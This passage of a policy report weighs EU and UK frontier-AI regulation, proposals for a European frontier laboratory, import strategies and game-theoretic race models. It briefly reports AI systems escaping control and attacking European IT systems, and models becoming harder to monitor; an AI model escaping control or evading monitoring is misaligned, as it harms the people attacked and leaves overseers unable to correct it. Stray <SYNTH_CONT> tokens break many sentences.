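The Act was more clearly useful after the incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Britain has no comparable law and would have to rely on the companies' goodwill for such answers. The Act may not deserve all the credit, though. The two companies' first reports to the Commission, made before the public knew of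 the incidents, were voluntary, according to *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express).

The British government has made the main objection to this argument. When members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres, the Cabinet Office replied that the country cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This is a good objection to a shutdown power, since an attacker abroad doesn't need a British data centre. It is weaker against duties on developers. If a developer makes a model safer in order to sell it in Europe, people elsewhere may benefit too, provided it sells the same version everywhere.

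### Duties that fall mostly on foreign companies

The AI Act's upper tier probably covered only American companies at first, and most companies in it are still foreign. Competitiveness arguments, by contrast, usually assume that a country's rules burden its own companies.

Days before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, SaferAI and other groups wrote to von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, lists Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament as signatories of what appears to be the same letter, since it has the same addressees and request. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's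 policy lead, wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which would leave almost every European company alone.

In November The Future Society and two other groups, CeSIA and Pour Demain, took a second letter to the EU's heads of government. They wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems after escaping control, although the Commission was still trying to establish where the EU had been affected. They made three requests:

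- The Commission should follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of a model from the market.
- The EU should be able to check what developers declare about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties rest on the developers' own statements.
- The EU should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

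The second request matters most, because a regulator that can't check a developer's tests has to trust the developer's account of them. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety. Finland and Estonia have no frontier developer. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, they have also called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and for investment in European ones.

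Opponents answer that these duties would still hurt European businesses if foreign developers withheld their products or released them late. Supporters can reply that developers hold things back even without a law. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, although Britain had no frontier law to avoid. The decision raised fears that American companies would keep new models under American control. But withholding a model from government testers is different from withholding it from British customers, so the decision shows that voluntary testing is fragile, not that binding rules cause no delays.

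Supporters of binding rules have a stronger case if they accept that the rules may delay access to some new models, and limit the duties to testing, security and reporting to reduce those delays. A company is unlikely to give up a large market to avoid such duties. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the rules are meant to delay its release until the developer has fixed it.

### What companies gain from rules on their suppliers

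Most European companies that use frontier AI buy it from other companies, so their interests are those of customers. Small-business associations argued in 2023 that their members needed documentation from developers to meet their own legal duties. Since August 2026, those members have also had a body they can complain to.

Suppose a small company builds software for hospitals on an American model and finds that the documentation leaves out a serious weakness. It can't inspect the model's training and is probably too small to negotiate special terms. But it can now report a suspected violation through a channel that the Commission opened for companies in its position, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The AI Office can then request documents, evaluate the model, order the developer to correct the problem and impose a fine,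 according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The company has no right to repairs, so information is the more certain benefit. The Office can act only if the developer has broken a rule, and inaccuracy alone may not break one. The Office also has few staff and is likely to put the most dangerous models first, as SaferAI wants.

Large customers could probably get the same information without a law by choosing suppliers that provide it, as opponents might argue, but small customers usually have to accept standard terms and have few frontier developers to choose from.

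Small businesses support only parts of the AI Act, however. The Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to delay the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready. Yet after the Hugging Face attack, the alliance complained that Europe had responded with "silence". It was asking for lighter duties on its members and firmer action against their suppliers. These positions are self-interested but consistent, because a company that knows more about its supplier's model can meet its own duties more cheaply.

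### Acting before a disaster

The fourth argument is that governments should legislate before a catastrophe. Those that wait until afterwards legislate in a hurry, and may write rules that are too broad or that address only the last accident. They may also act too late. The EU needed more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into law, and two more before it could fine a model provider. Touzet warned regulators not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

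In a House of Lords speech that Westminster Brief reproduces, Baroness Harding cited Britain's Warnock committee, which advised on fertility treatment in the 1980s and proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. Harding said that its work helped to set a global standard long before the science made it possible. This is true of the 14-day limit, since nobody could then keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long, though the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation had been born in 1978. The example shows that a legislature can usefully set a limit before anyone reaches it. But other countries had reason to follow Britain because it was a leader in that field, and a country without a leading AI developer can't count on the same respect.

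Sunak argued in 2023 that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet understand. The EU's experience partly supports his argument, because legislators had to add the duties for models halfway through drafting the AI Act. His argument is weaker against duties to test models and report incidents, because a government learns about the risks through these duties and can revise the details later.

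In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill. It cited the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights, a much wider subject than frontier models. A bill that broad would resemble the comprehensive one Kyle promised in 2025, and could stall for the same reasons. The committee's report therefore supports AI legislation in general more than a short law on testing.

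The Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by Holmes, also appeals to public opinion, arguing that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The YouGov poll that Control AI commissioned in four EU countries in 2023 also found strong support for holding developers liable. Results like these are evidence against the fear that rules would be unpopular, but they are poor evidence about competitiveness, since few of the people surveyed can judge what a rule would cost or whether it would work.

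### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

The most radical proposal was the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November, but the bill had little prospect of becoming law without the government's support.

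ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, defines superintelligence by its effects. It means an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody could safely wait for a system to demonstrate this, so the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

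- **Resources**, above all computing power. The largest suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what.
- **Skills**, namely hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in any of them.
- **Accelerants**, above all AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each main stage in advance. The draft prohibits this outright.

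Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Breaking the ban on automated AI research would carry the same penalties.

The draft would make much ordinary frontier research legally dangerous in Britain, even though superintelligence doesn't yet exist. A court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if a developer's work had materially improved a model's ability to hack, and new frontier models are often better at hacking than their predecessors. Failing to take the prescribed precautions could be enough to prove recklessness. A developer who took them could still be convicted, because the court would also have to consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the developer had ignored warnings.

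The bill is more vulnerable to the investment argument than the AI Act is, because its rules on development apply only to work done in Britain. They would burden Google DeepMind's London laboratory and leave a laboratory in California free to continue. The draft would also ban anyone from deploying or operating superintelligence, but a domestic ban offers little protection against a system abroad that can defeat armies. ControlAI accepts that Britain can't solve the problem alone, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page calls a domestic prohibition "a first step toward an international agreement". A similar American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced five days before Sobel's, would reach most of the leading developers directly.

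## The case for building frontier models at home or securing access to foreign ones

Rules can make a foreign model safer, but they can't guarantee that its developer will keep selling it in Europe. Some analysts therefore put capability before regulation. One group wants several governments to build a frontier model together. Another expects such a project to fail and would rather secure access to American models and get better at using them. Both doubt that any European country could reach the frontier alone.

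### A laboratory or an aircraft company

In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that two dozen countries run together. They were mainly concerned about scale. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of an older generation, while Microsoft reportedly wanted 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

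They asked for €30–35 billion over three years for computing power. The laboratory would focus on making AI trustworthy, which they consider an unsolved scientific problem that the EU cannot leave to foreign companies or to regulation alone. They therefore wanted the laboratory alongside the AI Act.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argued that research consortia, including the CERN proposals, were the wrong way to build AI models, because they have little access to risk capital and little incentive to make products that people use. It proposed a joint "Public AI Company" based on Airbus, which European governments set up to compete with Boeing. Each country would contribute an existing organisation, such as Mistral or a public supercomputing centre. The company would train models and sell them through one interface, while its national branches adapted them to local languages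 and ran them in local data centres.

The company would start with about four laboratories and first build demand for existing open models. Tan and colleagues had good reason to worry about finding customers, because in July 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide.

The Airbus comparison is more useful on ownership than on timing. Airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so a latecomer with a good design could still find buyers. A frontier model may keep its lead for only a few months, and a company that divides its work among countries to satisfy their governments will struggle to move that fast.

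Pooling the computers these countries already have would not be enough either. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The count is probably incomplete, but the United States had roughly fourteen times as much, so a coalition would have to buy most of the computing power it needed.

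### What $500 billion would buy

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) tried to estimate the cost of a project that could reach the frontier. He wrote in June 2026, just after an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models worldwide. He thinks the likely coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

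The project would have the structure of a private company, with a small group of highly paid founders and most of its money from national treasuries. He put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His separate estimates add up as follows:

| Item | Cost in $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers until those centres open | 25 |
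| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | 13 |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| American coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht calls these figures guesses and claims only that they have the right order of magnitude. One of the looser figures is $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, which is two to three times what his own salary range implies. The difference hardly affects the total, which depends mostly on the price of chips and data centres. He sets aside $80 billion for political support, more than he allows for staff, and describes it as "effectively a package of bribes".

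His budget for chips and data centres is about eight times what Juijn and colleagues asked for less than two years earlier. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a later commentary, puts the growth in development costs at a factor of 3.5 each year, which would be enough to explain the whole difference. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add another $100 billion.

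The project would also need more than the initial $500 billion. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. Leicht estimates that this model would be useful for about three months before the project needed a better one. American developers pay for the next model out of sales, but the coalition would have few customers at first. It might have to steer its own companies towards the project's models and keep subsidising those models.

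Leicht doesn't expect any government to agree to this. One reader, guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, called the essay the best thing written on the subject but feared it could become a case for doing nothing. The fear is reasonable, because Leicht thinks a project that falls short of the frontier isn't worth pursuing as an answer to dependence. But in the meantime he recommends bargaining for access.

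### Importing models and adapting to them

In *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026), Leicht and Ball argued that countries without a frontier developer can still win the race to adapt AI to their governments and economies. They wanted these countries to stop "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". In the executive summary on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, they set four tasks: guarantee access to foreign models, reform public services so they can use AI, occupy a valuable place in the supply chain, and support citizens when income moves from workers to the owners of capital and from their country to the places that build AI.

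Like Draghi, they reason that most of the gains go to countries that use the technology well. European readers may be wary of American interests here, because Carnegie now lists Ball as an adviser on AI at the White House, and Leicht had just co-written a report on how the United States could export more AI to its allies. The advice could still be right, since a carmaker in Stuttgart gains nothing from choosing a worse model just because it is European.

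A week earlier, Leicht (2026), in *Import Imperatives*, had explained how to make imports more reliable. He wanted governments to negotiate framework agreements with the main developers instead of leaving each company to buy a subscription. He distinguished three dangers:

- A supplier may raise its prices or sell a weaker version. A buyer can guard against this by keeping its software compatible with several models.
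- Suppliers may run short of computing power and serve other customers first. Contracts with providers in several countries help, as do some domestic data centres.
- An exporting government may cut a country off. Leicht thought no one could rule this out at a bearable cost, but he suggested secure domestic computers for national security work, and a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies.

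Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* also suggested that a European country could offer American developers the sites and electricity they are short of, in return for guaranteed use of the models that run there. Leicht thought the US government would find it hard to break such a deal, because the United States would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for.

Leicht himself makes the best argument against this. In *The Moonshot* he wrote that no economic incentive truly binds the present American administration, which had not seriously considered the effect on allies when it restricted Anthropic's models. The June order's restrictions also depended on who used a model, so a data centre in Norway would not by itself have protected its Norwegian users. A deal over sites gives the American government more to lose from a cut-off, but it can't prevent one.

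### How far Leicht changed his mind

In February Leicht wrote that the "core mistake" of middle powers was to conclude that they should build their own frontier AI because it is important. In June he wrote that sceptics, himself included, had dismissed the idea "too readily". He was no more hopeful about Europe's abilities, but he had become less confident that allies could rely on the United States, which makes importing models look much riskier.

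His practical advice changed less. Reed introduces him as someone who thinks middle powers should build frontier models together, but in the interview he still prefers that they join the American supply chain in the near term. *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, which he also wrote after the June order, again warns against chasing self-sufficiency. He therefore proposes building as a response to a worst case that he now takes more seriously.

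He changed his view of developers that stay a few months behind the frontier. In February he valued them as a fallback, but in June he argued that they solve the wrong problem. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, he argued, a second-best one won't make up for the loss, and if it doesn't, importing the best models is cheaper.

### Strategies that combine the two

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four options, each with a price. Outside the United States and China, a country can:

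- specialise in something the whole industry needs, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's chip-making machines, although it must guess correctly what the industry will need in ten years;
- align itself with one of the two superpowers, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States, and perhaps have to accept its partner's rules and values;
- share computing power, research and bargaining with other countries, as EU members do, which makes each of them harder to isolate but slows decisions;
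- hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with a few domestic systems, as Japan does, which takes great technical skill and may make all the suppliers' governments suspicious.

Chatham House expects the EU to gain some autonomy by sharing but says the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader". Countries can mix these options, as the Dutch do by both specialising and sharing.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), specialists in cyber security and AI at the University of Surrey, offer a more detailed plan in *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper that has not been peer reviewed. They start from the risk that a country under attack loses the models it uses for defence. They think only the United States and China can train frontier models, but a country can control inference, which means running a model that someone has already trained, for far less money.

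Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that an important organisation have two independent suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, and an open-weight model as a reserve. It should store the reserve model's weights on its own premises, have enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching over. They also want governments to negotiate notice periods and exemptions for allies, as they do for energy and defence supplies. Governments should keep paying for ordinary cyber security too, because most AI-assisted attacks still exploit old weaknesses such as unpatched software.

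For a country starting with little, domestic inference would cost an estimated tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost single-digit millions, and independent testing and staff training would cost tens of millions a year. The whole package would cost perhaps a thousandth of Leicht's project.

It would also do much less. The estimate covers only government and essential services, so most businesses would have to arrange their own reserve or stop work during a cut-off. The best open models are also very large. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, and a country with many users would need many times that number. Even so, this plan has an advantage over Leicht's in that each layer is useful on its own, so a government that completes only half of it has not wasted its money.

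*Is AI sovereignty possible* (Tabassi et al., 2026) favours a similar approach, which it calls "managed interdependence". It warns that sovereign projects can duplicate one another or leave the public with unused investments.

### What Europe has promised

The project closest to the CERN proposal is the Frontier AI Initiative of France, Germany and the European Commission. CFG describes it as a public-private non-profit that would develop more capable and more reliable models, with a launch planned for the first quarter of 2026. The founders promised the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, but CFG gives no budget. CFG also cites an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, so even the best-funded such non-profit could have too little money. Leicht calls the initiative a good idea that the Commission has watered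 down.

Most of the larger sums are for computers that many users would share. The table converts them at round rates of $1.15 to the euro and $1.35 to the pound.

| Programme | Sum | In dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, the EU's AI investment programme | €200 billion | $230 billion | A target for mobilising money, not a budget |
| EU network of AI computing centres | €20 billion | $23 billion | Announced, probably part of the InvestAI target |
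| Frontier AI Initiative | No figure | – | Announced |
| British public computing, to 2030 | £2 billion | $2.7 billion | Committed and partly spent |
| British Sovereign AI Unit, which backs domestic firms | £500 million | $0.7 billion | Committed, with investment since April 2026 |
| British AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | Announced, with a £750 million supercomputer planned for 2030 |

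Britain has the clearest results so far. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold within a year of the January 2025 action plan.

Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster, Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. At that rate, the rent is $15 billion a year, not counting salaries or Anthropic's other data centres. The three British sums total $4.9 billion if none of them overlap, which would cover less than four months of rent. The EU's €20 billion would cover about a year and a half.

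The comparison is a little unfair to the governments, because they would own their machines. But they are also spreading the money over several years and many users, while Anthropic can use a whole cluster for its own models. For the wider industry, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026.

The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, another of Musk's sites, which has some 550,000. They would have about a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. According to Chatham House, the €20 billion is about 5% of the $500 billion for Stargate, an American data centre project.

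These programmes can support research, national models and a good deal of inference, but they are far too small for building frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that British official documents don't claim otherwise.

### Control without control of the chips

A European laboratory would train its models on American chips, at least for the next few years. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the same dependence in the "sovereign AI" that Washington offers its partners, who decide how to configure a system while the underlying chips, models and cloud services remain American. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national projects, about 70% of which have a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners are American.

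How much this matters depends on whether a country rents its computing power or owns it. A laboratory that rents from an American cloud company can lose its computing power as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost their models. A laboratory that owns its chips and stores its models at home can keep running them after the United States bans further exports, but it couldn't replace or add to those chips, so it would soon fall behind the frontier.

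Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that American chip companies need if Washington blocks chip sales to it. Nvidia would then lobby on the coalition's behalf, which is plausible because Nvidia wants many customers. But the United States could retaliate in other ways, for example with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence on Ukraine, and Leicht admits that no AI policy can protect Europe against that. The plan would also use up much of Europe's bargaining power on a project that might fail.

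### Whether an older model is good enough

A model some months old is probably sufficient for most office work. ORF Middle East goes further and claims that Chinese open-weight models are already sufficient for most business uses, at a fraction of the American price. A country that wants to train such a model itself can also expect costs to fall. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model which cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

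Cyber security is a harder test, because the defender's model has to match the attacker's. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. On 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

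The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. The tests also measured the ability to attack, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model. Their description of an older model as "a floor, not parity" seems right.

Leicht objects to second-best developers on the assumption that access will be either reliable or gone for good. The June cut-off was temporary for the more widely used of the two models, which foreign customers got back within three weeks. A hospital would have managed with last year's model for those weeks, but without any reserve it might have had to stop work that relied on the model. An older model is therefore good insurance against short interruptions. Leicht's objection is much stronger if the interruption is permanent, because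 second-best developers learn partly by using and imitating the best models and could no longer do either.

Europeans might not be able to share such a model freely. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Reed, Leicht considers a developer that stays four months behind American companies and gives its models away. He doubts that the US government would accept this, because those companies would have only four months to sell each new model.

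### A public laboratory and its regulator

A government that has put billions into a laboratory has a reason to regulate it lightly. France opposed duties for foundation models in 2023, the same year its state investment bank put money into Mistral. The EU could face a sharper conflict of interest, because the Commission is a founder of the Frontier AI Initiative and would also have to supervise, through the AI Office, any model the initiative put on the market. Leicht's plan would add to the pressure, since each government would appoint a senior official whose job includes warning ministers when they are close to impeding the project.

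The cost of compliance does not justify exempting a public laboratory from the rules. Mensch said Mistral can afford a compliance team of five, and a project with a $500 billion budget could easily afford one too. A public laboratory could also find safety duties easier to accept than a private company does. CFG expects non-profit status to shield researchers from commercial pressure to release models quickly, and it wants them to work on interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. Regulators could also use the results to test American models.

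If a European laboratory produced a competitive model while meeting the AI Act's duties, opponents would find it harder to argue that the duties prevent this. A request for an exemption would give them their best evidence yet, and the Commission would be a poor judge of that request if it had founded the laboratory. The Commission could leave the safety tests to the independent evaluators that Finland and Estonia have already called for, which would also make a favourable result easier to believe.

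## Whether a race argument holds for a country that is behind

A European laboratory that asked for an exemption from safety duties would probably say that it couldn't afford to lose time to its American and Chinese rivals. This is a race argument, and it needs five premises:

1. There is a contest.
2. A country's position in the contest matters.
3. The rule slows the domestic developer more than its rivals.
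4. The rivals' governments will not adopt the same rule.
5. The lost position costs more than the added safety is worth.

People usually make the race argument for a country in or near the lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the American and Chinese versions. He thinks they depend on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules delay development enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty development removes. He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China at the time.

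If leads vanish that quickly, a leader gains little by giving up safety for speed. The same figures are somewhat reassuring for a country that is behind, because a developer can make up a lost month. However, the country that caught up was China, and Europe has not yet done the same.

Being behind affects each premise of the race argument. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of specialists' views on EU policy, quotes one expert who rejected the first premise and wanted to "extract Europe from the AI race mentality". Even if Europe declines to compete, its companies may still lose customers to companies that do.

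The second premise is weaker for a country that is behind. A developer with a two-month lead loses half of it if a rule delays it by one month. A developer that falls from 12 months behind the leader to 13 keeps its rank, unless another developer is close behind it.

The third and fourth premises depend on whom the rule covers. An American rule mostly binds American companies, so the United States has to worry about what China will do. A European rule can bind American companies that sell in Europe, even if the United States never adopts it. Only the fifth premise may be stronger for a country that is behind, because slowing a developer far from the frontier may add little safety.

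Whether the race argument holds also depends heavily on what developers are competing for. They may be trying to reach a decisive capability first, win customers, or keep enough capability at home to avoid depending on foreign models.

### Reaching a decisive capability first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race in which the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful AI gains an irreversible advantage. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means a lower score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

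A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can win only if its safety is more than Δ below the leader's. Winning is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety and *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team has no reason to lower its safety to win if *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

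With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 or more removes the danger, because the leader can take every precaution and the follower would not benefit from winning by taking fewer.

In this model, the race argument fails for a distant follower because dropping its safety rules would not win it the race. If a follower did get close, it would make the race more dangerous. Halving a lead of 0.5, for example, raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects the result, so a month's delay to a European developer, which is not in the top two, would not change it.

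Adding a team can also make the race more dangerous. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest possible capability. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 75% with four. A new coalition laboratory like the one whose cost Leicht estimated might therefore increase the risk, unless it cooperated or merged with an existing team.

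### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the most capable team is certain to win if every team is equally careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state's chance of winning depends on the difference in performance and on how decisive such differences are. A state that is half a unit behind has a 38% chance when decisiveness is 1, but less than 1% when decisiveness is 10. A follower may therefore have some chance of winning if nobody knows which line of research will succeed. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart.

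*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, gives a similar result. In this model, a trailing state waits until it has caught up before it deploys a risky technology, provided that it is weak or that the two rivals are only moderately hostile. Both conditions seem to apply to European countries, which are far behind the United States and allied with it, despite their disputes.

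People may take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 participants who played an AI race in pairs. In each round, players could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward but increased the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often.

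This evidence is weak. The experiment did not support the hypotheses registered in advance, and the researchers found the effect of falling behind only in later exploratory analysis. In their full model, the effect was statistically significant only when they accounted for each player's first move. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round was a better predictor than falling behind. The gaps between players were also small, at most two and a half steps after five rounds, so the players were more like close rivals than like Mistral and OpenAI. The experiment does suggest why a government might drop a rule out of fear even when it has little chance of winning.

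The length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race as a series of steps, distinguishes races that end soon from races that end late. A developer 12 months behind has almost certainly lost already if the race ends within a year, but if it lasts ten years, one month is a small part of the time left to catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues include no government, so their model can't show directly what happens when a follower's government regulates the leader. But a legal minimum for safety is easy to add. Take the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and set the minimum at 0.6:

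| Who must meet the minimum | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader | Second team | Just under 0.4 | Just over 60% |
| Only the second team | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |

A minimum safety standard that binds only the leader makes it lose the race and makes nobody safer, as a race argument predicts. If the standard binds only the second team, that team is no worse off, because it was going to lose anyway, and the leader can take more care because its rival can no longer skimp on safety as much. If it binds both, the leader keeps its lead and the risk falls just as much as when it binds only the second team.

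A European rule on sales would work less well in practice, because a company racing for a decisive capability might use its best model internally and not sell it in Europe.

A country that is behind can also bargain instead of racing. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Europe could make such a deal only if the leader thought Europe might otherwise become a dangerous competitor.

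### Winning customers

Competition in a market has no fixed end, and several developers can make money at once, so a race argument is more plausible here for a company that is behind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists what early developers gain: a reputation, resources such as data, hardware and talent, and customers who would find it costly to switch. A leader's customers may wait out a month's delay, but a hospital or bank that might have tried a weak entrant's model may by then have signed a contract with another developer.

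Small companies also have less money to get through a delay. A month hardly matters to a leader like Google, which can pay its researchers from advertising revenue, but a start-up with enough cash for a year uses up a twelfth of it. If the delay comes just before the start-up has to raise more money, investors will see higher costs and no new product, and the start-up could go out of business.

Customers who choose a developer that is already 12 months behind mostly do so because it is cheaper, works better in their language, lets them run the model on their own computers or is not American. Most of those reasons are just as strong if the model comes out a month later. Mistral has sold itself partly on independence from American suppliers, and a customer who wants that has few other European developers to choose from. A short delay is therefore most harmful to an entrant that competes directly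 on performance.

### Keeping enough capability to avoid dependence

A country that worries about dependence needs a model good enough for essential work, and people who can maintain it, in case a foreign supplier withdraws. It does not need to come first or sell widely. Leicht warned in *The Awareness Gap* that Washington might restrict where developers store their models abroad, or attach political conditions to online access. He also pointed out that other countries can't easily tax American developers, so they could lose jobs to AI without gaining the revenue to support the unemployed.

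Foreign customers provide a growing share of American developers' revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes withdrawal commercially unattractive, but the June 2026 order shows that the American government can override the developers' preferences.

For a country that is already behind, falling another month behind rarely matters in itself. A model that is 13 months old can sort medical records about as well as one that is 12 months old. The extra month matters if the country's supplier cuts off access during that time, or if the delay helps drive the only domestic developer out of business. Losing the developer is more serious, because a country can't quickly replace a team that has trained large models. A race argument can therefore be stronger for a weak country than for a strong one, which would still have other developers if one failed.

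This supports helping the developer survive, but a government can do that while keeping the rule, by buying the developer's products or investing in it. It seems to Leicht that the great powers at the frontier are planning five projects for every one that middle powers announce. Saving a month on compliance would do little to close that gap.

### A rule that costs one month

How much a rule sets back a domestic developer depends on which companies it covers. Suppose the developer releases a model 12 months after the leading foreign company releases one of the same quality, and a new rule delays any release it covers by one month. Suppose also that foreign companies obey the rule but still release their models on time elsewhere.

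| Who must follow the rule | Gap at home | Gap abroad | When users at home get the leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 12 months | On time |
| Only companies based at home | 13 months | 13 months | On time |
| Every company that sells at home | 12 months | 12 months, or 13 if the domestic developer also waits abroad | One month late |
| Every company above a threshold that spares the domestic developer | 11 months | 12 months | One month late |

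Only a rule limited to companies based at home puts the domestic developer further behind in its own market. If the rule covers every seller, it delays both companies by a month there and the gap stays the same. If a threshold exempts the domestic developer, the rule brings that developer a month closer to the leader in the home market. The AI Act roughly fit this last case when its threshold covered only American companies. Mistral's largest model may now have crossed the threshold, in which case the row for every seller would apply to Mistral.

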